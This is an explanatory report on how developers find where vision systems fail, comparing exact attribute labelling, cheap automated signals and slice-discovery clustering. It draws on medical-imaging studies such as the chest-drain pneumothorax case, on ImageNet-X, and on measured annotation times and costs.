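# Exact labels or cheap automated signals: the trade-off in finding where vision systems fail

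## What does it take to find out where a vision system fails?

A vision system is a computer program that takes an image and returns an answer about what it shows. Hospitals use vision systems to flag signs of disease on X-rays, and cars use them to brake for pedestrians. Almost all of them are neural networks, which learn from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer, so developers cannot tell from the code which images a system will get wrong and have to test it. A test usually produces an average score over many images, but a system with a very good average may still fail repeatedly on one kind of image. People can search for that kind of image by labelling every property of the test images that might matter, which is precise but expensive, or by using automatic signals, which cost little but give less information about what went wrong.

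A classifier assigns a whole image to one of several fixed categories, such as "enlarged heart" or "normal heart". A detector locates the individual objects in an image, draws a box around each and names it. To test either one, the developer sets aside images that are not used in training, called the held-out test set, and people record the right answer for each image, called the task label. The error rate is the share of test images on which the system's answer differs from the task label, and accuracy is the remaining share. This measure is too coarse for a detector, which may find nine pedestrians in a photograph and miss a tenth. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on detector failures, argues that the search for failures has to examine each object and account for how the objects are positioned relative to one another.

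Accuracy is also a poor guide when the system is looking for something rare. Precision, the share of the system's alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real cases it catches, are more informative. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and it was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. Its recall, which physicians call sensitivity, was 47%, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was high because most of the images showed no enlarged heart, and the classifier was right on 94% of those (its specificity).

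Most systems also attach a confidence score to each answer, usually a number between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". Lowering the threshold raises recall but generally lowers precision. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues measured how well ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, picks out cars among 50,000 photographs. Given one photograph of a car and one of something else, it gave the car the higher score 99.77% of the time. Even so, no threshold brought both precision and recall above 85%.

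Before it produces an answer, a neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images have embeddings that lie close together, so a program can group them without anyone having described them. A vision-language model relates images to text. For example, CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, places photographs and phrases in the same embedding space, so a picture of a street after dark lies near the words "a street at night".

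### Slices and systematic failures

Suppose a classifier has to report whether a street photograph contains a pedestrian. It is right on 950 of 1,000 test photographs, an accuracy of 95%. Forty of the photographs were taken at night, and it is right on only 20 of those, an accuracy of 50%. On the 960 daytime photographs it is right 930 times, an accuracy of 96.9%. A developer who sees only the 95% cannot distinguish this classifier from one that is equally accurate by day and by night.

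The arithmetic is a weighted average:

overall error = (share of night images × error at night) + (share of other images × error on them) = 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0.031 ≈ 0.05

Night photographs have a weight of only 0.04, so they hardly affect the total score. A classifier that failed on every one of them would still score 93%. A new version that made 15 errors by day and 30 at night would score 95.5% and look like an improvement.

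A slice is a subset of the images that share a property a person can name, here "taken at night". Its prevalence is its share of all images, here 4%. A group is coherent if its images share one describable property, unlike forty photographs drawn at random. A systematic failure is a clearly higher error rate on a slice than on the test set as a whole. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use the term "blindspot" and compare the slice with the rest of the images, which gives almost the same result when the slice is small. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, require performance on the slice to be lower than performance elsewhere by more than a margin ε, which they leave to the application and set at 10 percentage points of accuracy for the classifiers they trained.

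The fewer the images, the larger a gap in error rates must be to be credible. Twenty errors in forty night photographs put the true error rate at night between about 35% and 65%, a wide range but far above 3%. With only four night photographs, there would be a nearly one in five chance of at least one error even if darkness made no difference.

A gap in accuracy can also come from the mix of labels in a group. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort their X-rays into 15 groups, and accuracy in the worst group was 61%. About 61% of the images in that group showed an enlarged heart, several times the usual share. With its ordinary recall of 47% and specificity of 94%, the classifier would have been right on only about 65% of such a group, so the mix of labels explains most of the drop in accuracy. The classifier still behaved abnormally in this group, because it answered "enlarged"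 for nearly every image, whether or not the heart was enlarged. To separate the two effects, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares only images with the same task label. It compares pedestrians at night with pedestrians by day, and empty streets with other empty streets.

Some slices take more than one property to describe, and a table that lists one property at a time can miss them. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect neckties using images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 recorded properties each. They chose training images in which neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together. The classifier was right for 99.1% of all people without a necktie, but for only 51.9% of those who also wore glasses. (The code printed beside the second figure counts false alarms instead of correct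 answers, so the value may be 48.1%, but the gap is much the same.) *CIFA* (2026), a paper on face analysis, warns of similar combinations, in which lighting, pose or a partly covered face interacts with a demographic attribute.

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians shows the same pattern outside the laboratory. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that it reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but this figure does not hold on dark roads. Newer cars do better at night, according to AASHTO Journal's article *AAA*. In tests by the American motoring club AAA, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025.

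### How often, on which images, on what kind of image

A test can yield three levels of information about failure, and they need different labels.

To learn how often a vision system makes mistakes, a developer needs task labels for a random sample of images. A few hundred may be enough, and the estimated error rate also applies to unlabelled images from the same source.

A developer needs a task label for every image to learn which ones the classifier gets wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the car classifier's predictions disagreed with the labels on 155 photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues print them all and invite the reader to look for a pattern, which is slow and difficult. Several of the photographs plainly show cars but are mislabeled "not a car", so the classifier was right about them.

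Finding out what kind of image a vision system fails on requires knowing another property of each image, such as the lighting, the pose or the presence of a medical device. A record of such a property is called an attribute label. The correctly handled images must be labeled as well as the errors. In the street example, 20 of the 50 errors are night photographs. That share is alarming because night photographs make up only 4% of the test set. If they made up 40%, the system would be no worse on them than on other images. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, but an algorithm returns the misclassified 10% as a group, and the user concludes that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. Until someone has counted the successes too, "the model does worse on zebras with people" is a hypothesis, stated in words but not yet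 measured.

Either type of label can come from a person or a machine. An exact label is one a person assigns by following a written definition. It serves as the reference, although it can be wrong, as the unlabelled cars show. A proxy label is one a model assigns in a person's place.

### What the search costs

The most visible expense is annotating images before the test. The work grows with the number of images multiplied by the number of properties, so labelling ten attributes on 1,000 photographs takes 10,000 judgements, on top of the task labels. Plumb and colleagues point out that the developer must also anticipate every relevant type of failure to know which attributes to collect. Bissoto and colleagues add that in medicine, privacy limits what a hospital may record. They cite a review of AI-assisted medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which fewer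 than 19% of the devices came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity.

In human review after the test, people look at errors, or groups of errors, and decide what they have in common. Budgets tend to omit this time because engineers or physicians do the review rather than hired annotators.

Computing is usually the smallest requirement, but it can grow quickly when a program tries combinations of attributes. Ten attributes with four possible values each allow almost ten million combinations, most of which match no image in a test set of 1,000. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) discards every combination with fewer than ten images, along with all its subdivisions, and reports a search 510 times faster than the naive one.

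A slice discovery method searches for slices with high error without using attribute labels, typically by clustering embeddings. Such methods are often called "unsupervised", but they still need human labour. In the formal definitions of both Plumb and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues, the input is a trained classifier and a set of images that already have task labels. The output is a set of groups without reliable names, so a person has to look through each group to find out what it contains, and this can fail. Bissoto and colleagues had more than 80 recorded factors to describe their 15 groups, yet seven of the descriptions still include the word "unknown". The worst group is described as "positive preds", meaning that the classifier tended to predict positive. A radiologist could not use that description to recognise the next such X-ray, because it describes the classifier's output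 and not the image.

| Approach | Information it can yield | Labels before the test | Human review afterwards | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact annotation | What kind of image, for every property on the list | Task and attribute labels from people | Little: reading a table of error rates | Negligible |
| Cheap signals, such as the confidence score | An estimate of how often and on which images | None to compute the signal; some task labels to check it | Inspecting the images that the signal picks out | One run of the system, or several |
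| Slice discovery | Groups of images with many errors, each a candidate for a slice | Task labels | Inspecting, naming and checking every group | An embedding for each image, then clustering |

Exact annotation gives the developer certainty about the listed properties but no information about any others. Slice discovery can find a property that nobody had thought of, and much of the work comes after the test instead of before it.

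### Why the kind of image matters

A developer who knows only the error rate can collect more training images of every sort, but can't tell whether they will help. A description of the failing slice suggests a cause. Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of slice. Some are rare in the training data, such as photographs taken at night. In others, a misleading correlation breaks down, as when a classifier for collapsed lungs has come to rely on the chest drain used to treat them and the image shows no drain. In the third kind, the training labels are often wrong. More night photographs would help in the first case, but mislabelled images have to be relabelled. Some training procedures give extra weight to the group with the highest error, but the usual versions work only if the developer knows which images belong to that group.

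The decision to deploy also depends on the slice, because a hospital whose patients mostly fall into it will not get the average accuracy. The FDA's non-binding draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers plan subgroup analyses in advance, according to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*. Manufacturers can do this only for subgroups they have already thought of.

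A test by the German motoring club ADAC in October 2026 shows how exactly a failure has to be named. ADAC tested the emergency brakes of six cars at night with dummies. According to dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, all six braked in time for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest, and all detected a child in dark clothes. Nearly all failed with a child in reflective clothing, and nearly all missed an adult in standard reflective workwear or reacted too late. Both "pedestrians at night" and "people in reflective clothing" would have been too broad, since the cars braked for the adult in the vest. ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground cause the failures. They blame the software that classifies road users more than the cameras or other sensors, so an update might fix some of the cars. The test was a spot check of six cars at different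 speeds, and ADAC warns against applying one model's results to another. Pedestrian braking has been compulsory for newly registered cars since July 2026, but the law does not require it to work in this scenario. ADAC still advises parents to send their children to school in reflective clothing, because being visible to drivers protects them more than a failing brake assistant endangers them.

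## What happened when labelling, auditing and clustering were tried on medical images?

ADAC could decide in advance what its dummies wore, but a hospital tests a classifier on X-rays it already has, often without a record of the properties that turn out to matter. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of finding a slice that nobody has labelled. It calls the existence of such slices "hidden stratification". Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues published a longer, peer-reviewed version with the same title in 2020.

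### Three routes to an unlabelled slice

A schema is the list of labels that a dataset uses. In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list before looking at any errors, for example by dividing hip fractures by location, and labels every test image with it. Professional bodies could agree on such lists so that all developers report results for the same slices. The method cannot reveal a slice that the expert leaves out, and labelling every conceivable slice may be impossible in practice. A new treatment or disease can also make the list obsolete.

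In error auditing, an expert looks through the classifier's errors for what they have in common, and the suspected property is labelled only afterwards. This takes less work and doesn't require guessing the slice beforehand, but it depends on the expert's ability to spot patterns. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry most about slices that are rare but important to patients, because an auditor may see only a few examples.

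Algorithmic measurement, an early form of slice discovery, uses a program to flag any cluster of test images with a high error rate. A person still has to review the clusters but no longer has to find a pattern among scattered errors. The method works only if the images in a slice lie close together in the embedding space.

All three routes need extra labels or review only for the test set, which is much smaller than the training set.

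### Labelling in advance

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first tried schema completion on CIFAR-100, a public collection of 60,000 everyday photographs in 20 broad categories, each divided into five narrower ones. They trained a classifier on the broad categories and calculated its accuracy for each narrow one. For the worst, accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower than for their broad category as a whole. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random within each broad category, the variance in accuracy between groups fell by 66% on average, so chance could not explain most of the differences.

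They then deliberately damaged the training data. Removing three quarters of the dolphin images lowered accuracy for dolphins from 78% to 64%, but for marine mammals as a whole only from 69% to 65%. Mislabelling a quarter of the mountain photographs lowered accuracy for mountains from 90% to 73%, but for their broad category only from 87% to 82%.

The hip-fracture classifier they examined next seemed almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.994. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen image with a fracture higher than one without. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

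Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled 643 fractures by location and appearance. The classifier's sensitivity (recall) was 98.1% overall, but 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% on the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. It missed about twelve fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only one in eight of the total. Because there were only 38 subtle fractures, the true sensitivity for them could be anywhere between about 76% and 96%, but even the upper end is below the overall figure.

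Rarity alone does not explain these results, because fractures just below the hip were even rarer, with 29 cases, and sensitivity there was 0.957, not significantly below the overall figure. The AUCs for the slices did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. At a threshold low enough to flag half of the healthy hips, the classifier caught every cervical fracture and 95% of the subtle ones. The main problem was that the missed fractures scored too low for the threshold in use, which a developer who looked only at AUC would not have noticed.

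MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays, has only two labels, "normal" and "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner divided some of the abnormal images into narrower types. A classifier trained on the original labels achieved an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images with metal implants and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Implants were the rarest of the types he labelled, but metal is bright and easy to see on an X-ray. Degenerative disease was the most common, at 43%, yet the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, so they doubt that the large gap in performance matters to patients.

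Researchers still label slices in advance when they know what to look for. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* links missed abnormalities in mammograms to architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. They needed labels for more than one of these properties to separate their effects.

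### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray but does not cause the disease.

For the error audit, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and an existing classifier that reproduced well-known published results. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the drains in the test set so that the pattern could be measured.

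The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, those cases dominated the overall figure. Weighting the two results 80 to 20 would give 0.91 if the classifier had faced the same X-rays without a pneumothorax in both comparisons. The paper does not explain the difference. When the classifier reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if the image showed a drain and 60% of the time if it did not. Even at a threshold that would falsely flag half of the X-rays without a pneumothorax, it missed 15% of the cases without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one.

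The untreated cases matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and an alarm can still help the patient. If there is a drain, a physician has already found the pneumothorax and begun to treat it, so the remaining danger is small. A regulator who saw only the 0.87 score would be judging the classifier mainly on patients who no longer needed it.

The gap probably has more than one cause. Small untreated pneumothoraces are so faint that radiologists often miss them too, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this may widen the gap. Measuring how much the classifier relies on the drain itself would require comparing treated and untreated cases that are equally hard to see.

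It helped the auditor in this case that any radiologist can recognise a drain and that one in five pneumothoraces belonged to the failing slice. Later guidance relies less on a single reader. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) combines error review with tests on chosen subgroups and on deliberately difficult inputs, and recommends that developers and users share responsibility for the audit.

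### What the clusters contained

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then asked whether a simple program could have found the same slices. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, in the following way:

1. Take all test images in one category, such as every X-ray with a pneumothorax, and record the classifier's embedding of each just before it produces its answer.
2. Choose a number of clusters, k, and place k centres among the embeddings. Assign each image to the nearest centre, move each centre to the average of its images, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. Do this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
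3. For each k, ignore clusters with 100 images or fewer. Among the rest, pick the two whose error rates differ most and call them the high-error and the low-error cluster.
4. Of the four pairs this produces, keep the one whose centres are farthest apart.
5. Have a person compare the two clusters and look for the difference.

They checked the result against the labels they already had:

| Images | Property | Share in high-error cluster | Share in low-error cluster | Share overall |
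|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (CXR-14) | Chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores (CIFAR-100) | Bear | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes (CIFAR-100) | Forest | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Household objects (CIFAR-100) | Lamp | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Abnormal bones and joints (MURA) | Metal implant | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal bones and joints (MURA) | Degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

On the chest X-rays, k-means separated treated from untreated patients quite well without information about drains. On MURA, the clusters differed by only three or four points. The high-error cluster had slightly more images with metal, although the classifier did best on those. Degenerative disease, the classifier's real weakness, was uncommon in both clusters, so most of those images were apparently in clusters the procedure did not select.

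The success on chest X-rays could be recognised only because a radiologist had labelled the drains. Without those labels, the output would have been just two sets of more than 100 X-rays each. A radiologist looking through them might well have noticed the drains, but the study did not test this. On MURA, the clusters would have given a radiologist little reason to suspect degenerative disease.

The minimum cluster size also excludes small slices, so neither the 38 subtle nor the 81 cervical hip fractures could have formed their own cluster. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called their method a first attempt and doubted whether such clusters would be useful in practice. They thought slow human review might remain necessary.

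### Later work on the drain

The drain became a standard test case, and researchers had to find cheaper ways to label it. CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, does not come with drain labels. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no experience of medical images learned what drains look like from published material. They labelled images independently, discussed their disagreements and discarded any image they could not agree on, until they had 300 pneumothoraces with drains.

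Labels from non-experts can be fairly good. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023) compares them with the labels supplied with PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. Agreement on chest drains reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, but agreement was only moderate for two other kinds of tube.

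*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a network on a small set of labelled drains, applied it to all frontal X-rays in CheXpert and kept only its most confident answers as proxy labels. The network's AUC was 0.84, but this was measured on just 60 images.

A pneumothorax classifier can be built to work on untreated patients too. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) describe one that first locates the lungs and then also examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. They report comparable performance on x-rays with and without chest tubes, which are used to treat the condition. Most of them worked for IBM's medical imaging business, which had a commercial interest in the result.

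### Slice discovery on medical images in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies replace k-means with Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, or a variant of it. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the task labels from Domino's input. This lets a hospital sort new, unlabelled images into the groups, but it still needs task labels to measure accuracy in each group.

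The researchers first tested the method on X-rays with known faults. They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to the images, more often to images showing an enlarged heart, so that the classifier would learn to rely on these marks. Each image had the tag, the lines, both or neither. The method received no information about the marks, yet it produced groups whose accuracy matched that of the four true combinations. At least one other group matched none of them.

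Nobody knows the right grouping for unaltered images, so a test can only show whether the groups differ in accuracy and whether the images in each group have something in common. Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the classifier was only 5% accurate, so it must have called nearly all of the benign ones malignant. The groups matched recorded features such as colour and size fairly well, but sorting the images directly by those features did not reveal a failure this large.

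Bissoto and colleagues' 2026 study of enlarged hearts compares the 15 discovered groups with 17 groups based on recorded information, such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups and from 80% to 94% across the recorded ones. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups and from 39% to 60% across the recorded ones. The study concludes that discovery exposes larger gaps, but the comparison favours the discovery method, which sorts images partly by the classifier's predictions. Any group made up mostly of "enlarged" predictions will have high sensitivity and low specificity, whatever the images show. AUC depends less on this effect, and only one group in the whole comparison, "positive preds", had a significantly different AUC.

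They described each group by calculating how much more often each recorded property occurs inside it than outside it. The direction of the view and the presence of medical devices gave the strongest matches, and sex and ethnicity gave weak ones. Some differences remained unexplained. Two groups are both described as "support devices, unknown", but the classifier caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

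Many images in the second-worst group showed pacemakers. As with the chest drain, the researchers noticed this by looking at the images, and they could check it only against the 200 test images that had pacemaker labels.

The choice of embedding also affects the result. Bissoto and colleagues normally used CLIP, which was trained on ordinary pictures and captions. When they replaced it with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on medical images and text, the performance gaps were about as large but the groups were different. Four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease, compared with none under CLIP. A developer who runs only one of the two models will miss some candidate groups.

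Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, also found that appearance separates good from bad performance. Their co-author Carneiro also worked on the 2019 study. The team sorted images of skin lesions into seven clusters, and AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the six that contained malignant lesions. They describe the clusters' match with age and sex as weak, but their figures show a connection with age. In the cluster with the largest share of malignant lesions, 76% of the images came from patients over 60, compared with 21% in the cluster with none.

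Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Metadata* that discovered groups can be "clinically opaque", because physicians learn that something failed but not what. They prefer to have a model predict named attributes, such as age group or image quality, and to correct its predictions with a small labelled set.

#### Adding reports and technical data

A radiologist's report can also help name a failing group. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* combines the embedding of each X-ray with embeddings of its report and the technical data stored with the file. The method then looks for words that are more common in reports from the failing group than in reports on correctly classified images with the same task label.

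The researchers trained classifiers with deliberate faults and measured precision at 10, the share of a group's ten top-ranked images that belong to the faulty slice. One fault reversed the chest-drain problem, with tubes and other devices appearing mostly in training images of patients without a pneumothorax. Clustering on images alone gave a precision of 0.57, and adding technical data raised it to 0.64. The improvement was modest, since 47% of all misclassified images showed a device without any clustering. The most distinctive words included "tube" and "line", which would have pointed a developer to the cause.

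Technical data helped most when it recorded the feature behind the failures. For a classifier trained on too few side views of enlarged hearts, technical data alone scored 0.91, compared with 0.62 for images alone, because the file records the viewing direction. When the fault was wrong training labels, technical data alone scored only 0.36, and more than half of the runs produced no usable group. Taking all misclassified images scored 0.67.

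Each test set contained 300 X-rays, a fifth of them from the faulty slice. When the researchers raised that share to 30% in the experiment with wrong labels, every combination of inputs did better, so results on rarer slices would probably be worse.

#### Differences that an embedding may discard

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) raise a more basic objection to clustering embeddings in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. They work at AZmed, which sells software for reading X-rays. Training teaches a network to ignore differences irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the noise and sharpness typical of a particular machine, so the embedding retains little trace of them. But these differences can still cause errors when X-rays come from another hospital, and an algorithm that uses only embeddings cannot group those errors together.

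The argument fails in its strictest form because a classifier computes its answer from its embedding, so a difference that had completely disappeared from the embedding could not cause an error. But a faint trace might be enough to change the answer and still be too weak to form a cluster. The argument is also weaker when the embedding comes from a separate network such as CLIP, which was not trained to discard these differences in order to make a diagnosis. For example, the direction of the view was among the properties Bissoto and colleagues could most easily recognise in their CLIP-based groups.

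Halimi and colleagues use a Fourier transform instead of embeddings. The transform breaks each image into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, and they record how strong each level of detail is. They then cluster the images by the shape of this profile, ignoring its overall strength. AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of task labels, sometimes almost twice as much, so image detail is related to performance in some way.

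The most striking result was for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in CXR-14. The classifier, trained on CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.835 overall and between 0.824 and 0.863 in groups based on age, sex or view, but only 0.645 in the worst slice found by the new method.

That slice is probably a collection of unusual X-rays that need not resemble one another. Halimi and colleagues merge all clusters of fewer than ten images into one outlier group, and this group's AUC in the same test is also 0.645. Performance on outlier groups was worse than average in seven of nine tests on data from other hospitals and better in the other two. The researchers did not run an embedding-based slice discovery method on the same images, so they have not shown that such a method would have missed these failures. Visible features and patient data did not readily explain the differences. A hospital could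 use the method to send unusual X-rays to a radiologist, but a developer would still not know what kind of training image to add.

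## What does exact annotation reveal, and what does it cost?

With exact attribute labels, every failing slice comes with a description, unlike many of the clusters that algorithms found among X-rays. But somebody has to choose the properties, pay for the labels and find the mistakes in them.

### Sixteen properties of 50,000 photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators describe all 50,000 images in its validation set, which usually serves as the test set, and 12,000 of its training images. It is hard to say of a single photograph that the object is "small" or the light "dark", so the annotator saw each one beside three typical images of the same category and ticked every way in which it differed. The form offered 16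 factors:

- the object's pose or position, a partial view, and an object or a person blocking the view
- a smaller or larger object, and brighter or darker light
- a different background, other prominent objects, and a different style of image, such as a sketch
- a different colour, shape, texture or pattern, and an unusual subcategory, such as a minivan among cars

Annotators also described the differences in one sentence and named the main one in one word. After training and a check in which several people reviewed the same images, a single annotator labelled each photograph.

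The "typical" images were the three that ResNet-50, a common classifier, classified correctly with the most confidence. The attribute labels are therefore relative to these three images, so "darker" means darker than they are.

Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the validation images and background for 71%. Factors this common cannot explain much about errors, as the measure that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use makes clear:

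error ratio = error rate on images with the factor ÷ error rate on all images

The error ratio also equals the factor's share of the errors divided by its share of all images. Its share of the errors cannot exceed 100%, so a factor found in 80% of images cannot have an error ratio above 1.25.

For the main analysis, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore kept only one factor per image, using a language model to choose the ticked factor closest to the annotator's written explanation. This left 15,031 images for pose and 14,743 for background, but very few for the rarer factors. "Multiple objects" fell from 1,837 images to 41, and "style" from 574 to 44. Because a model made the final choice, the labels behind the main results are partly proxy labels. The researchers repeated the analysis with all ticked factors and report that their main conclusions held.

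One of the tested classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT), was right on 84% of the images. Its error ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for unusual texture, objects blocking the view and unusual subcategories, so it was wrong on about a third of those images. Most of the 209 classifiers whose accuracy the researchers plotted factor by factor struggled with those three factors and with unusual shapes and multiple objects, while pose, pattern, background and colour caused little extra trouble. Larger training sets raised accuracy on all factors, but training methods designed to make classifiers more robust did not help significantly. These results cover models available by early 2023, and later ones may have other weaknesses.

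Some of the slices are small even in a set of 50,000 images. Only 80 images have "object blocking" as their main factor, so if the measured error rate is one third, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%, and the error ratio from 1.5 to 2.7. Dividing the images further by type of object produces values that mean very little. For DINO, a network that learned from images without labels, the error ratio on birds is 12.9 for both blocked views and unusual shapes, and zero for four other factors. These extremes probably come from a few photographs that the network got all wrong or all right.

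The labels are more useful for comparing ways of training, because they reveal side effects that average accuracy does not. Developers often crop, recolour or blur training images at random to make a classifier less sensitive to such changes. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with different amounts of each. Recolouring made it more reliable on unusual colours and dark images but less reliable on unusual poses. Cropping improved its handling of pose and partial views but made it worse on subcategories.

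### Seconds, minutes and hours

Annotation time depends mostly on the kind of label. In *What's the Point*, Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) compared several kinds for PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object categories. Marking which categories appear takes about one second per category, or 20 seconds per image. An average image contains 1.5 of the categories, so 18.5 of those seconds are spent marking categories as absent. Also clicking once on an object of each category present takes a median of 2.4 seconds per click and raises the total only to 22.1 seconds. Drawing a rough squiggle instead of clicking raises it to 34.9 seconds.

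Outlining every object is far slower. Bearman and colleagues allow 79 seconds per outline and 2.8 objects per image, which brings the total to 239.7 seconds per image. They timed the clicks and squiggles themselves and took the other figures from earlier studies.

Of the common annotation tasks, assigning a category to every pixel of a street scene is the slowest. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. At that rate, its 5,000 finely labelled images took at least 7,500 hours. Another 20,000 images needed only rough outlines, and annotators had less than seven minutes for each. These outlines left about a third of the pixels unlabelled, but 97% of the labelled ones matched the fine version. *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation*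 (2022) reports similar times for another driving dataset, about 75 minutes per image for fine labels and 7 for coarse, based on ten images of each kind.

People have not become much faster at drawing boxes. Bearman and colleagues cite 10.2 seconds per box. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), drawing or checking a box took 6.29 to 11.59 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. But *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) reports only four seconds, plus one to move to the next image.

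| Label | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one category appears in an image | 1.29–3.47 seconds | *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* |
| A click on the first object of a category | 2.4 seconds | Bearman and colleagues |
| A box, drawn or checked | 6.29–11.59 seconds | *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* |
| The outline of one object | 79 seconds | Earlier figure used by Bearman and colleagues |
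| Rough outlines in a street scene | Under 7 minutes | Cordts and colleagues |
| Every pixel of a street scene | Over 90 minutes | Cordts and colleagues |

Most attribute labels resemble the first row, because they answer a yes-or-no question about a whole image. Nine such questions about 10,000 photographs make 90,000 judgements, which would take between 32 and 87 hours at those speeds. The crowd workers in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) earned €4.50 an hour, so the wages would come to about €145 to €390. That is cheap, but it assumes one answer per question and a property that anybody can recognise. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* collected at least 11 answers about each object, which took 16.5 to 21.1 seconds in total. At that rate, the nine questions would take more than 400 hours. Some properties also need an expert to recognise them, and a radiologist's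 time costs many times as much as a crowd worker's.

Asking simpler questions can save money even when the developer wants to know about individual pixels. Benenson and Ferrari (2022), in *From colouring-in to pointillism*, replaced outlines with yes-or-no questions about single points, such as whether the point lies on a dog. They collected 22.6 million answers covering 4,171 categories and found that such points are suitable for testing systems as well as training them.

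Automatic labels cost far less. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compares a labelling service that charges $0.036 per box with a model that draws the boxes. The model needed roughly 1/5,000 of the time people would take, at 1/100,000 of the service's price. But its boxes are proxy labels, and a developer who uses them as the reference cannot tell the model's mistakes from those of the system under test.

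### Nine attributes, 162 slices

The number of slices grows faster than the number of labels. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 slices based on a single attribute, since each divides the images into those with the property and those without it. There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine, and each pair of attributes gives four slices, such as "dark and blocked" or "dark and not blocked". Pairs therefore add 144 slices, for a total of 162. In general, combinations of k out of m attributes give

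m! ÷ (k! × (m − k)!) × 2ᵏ

slices, so triples would add another 672.

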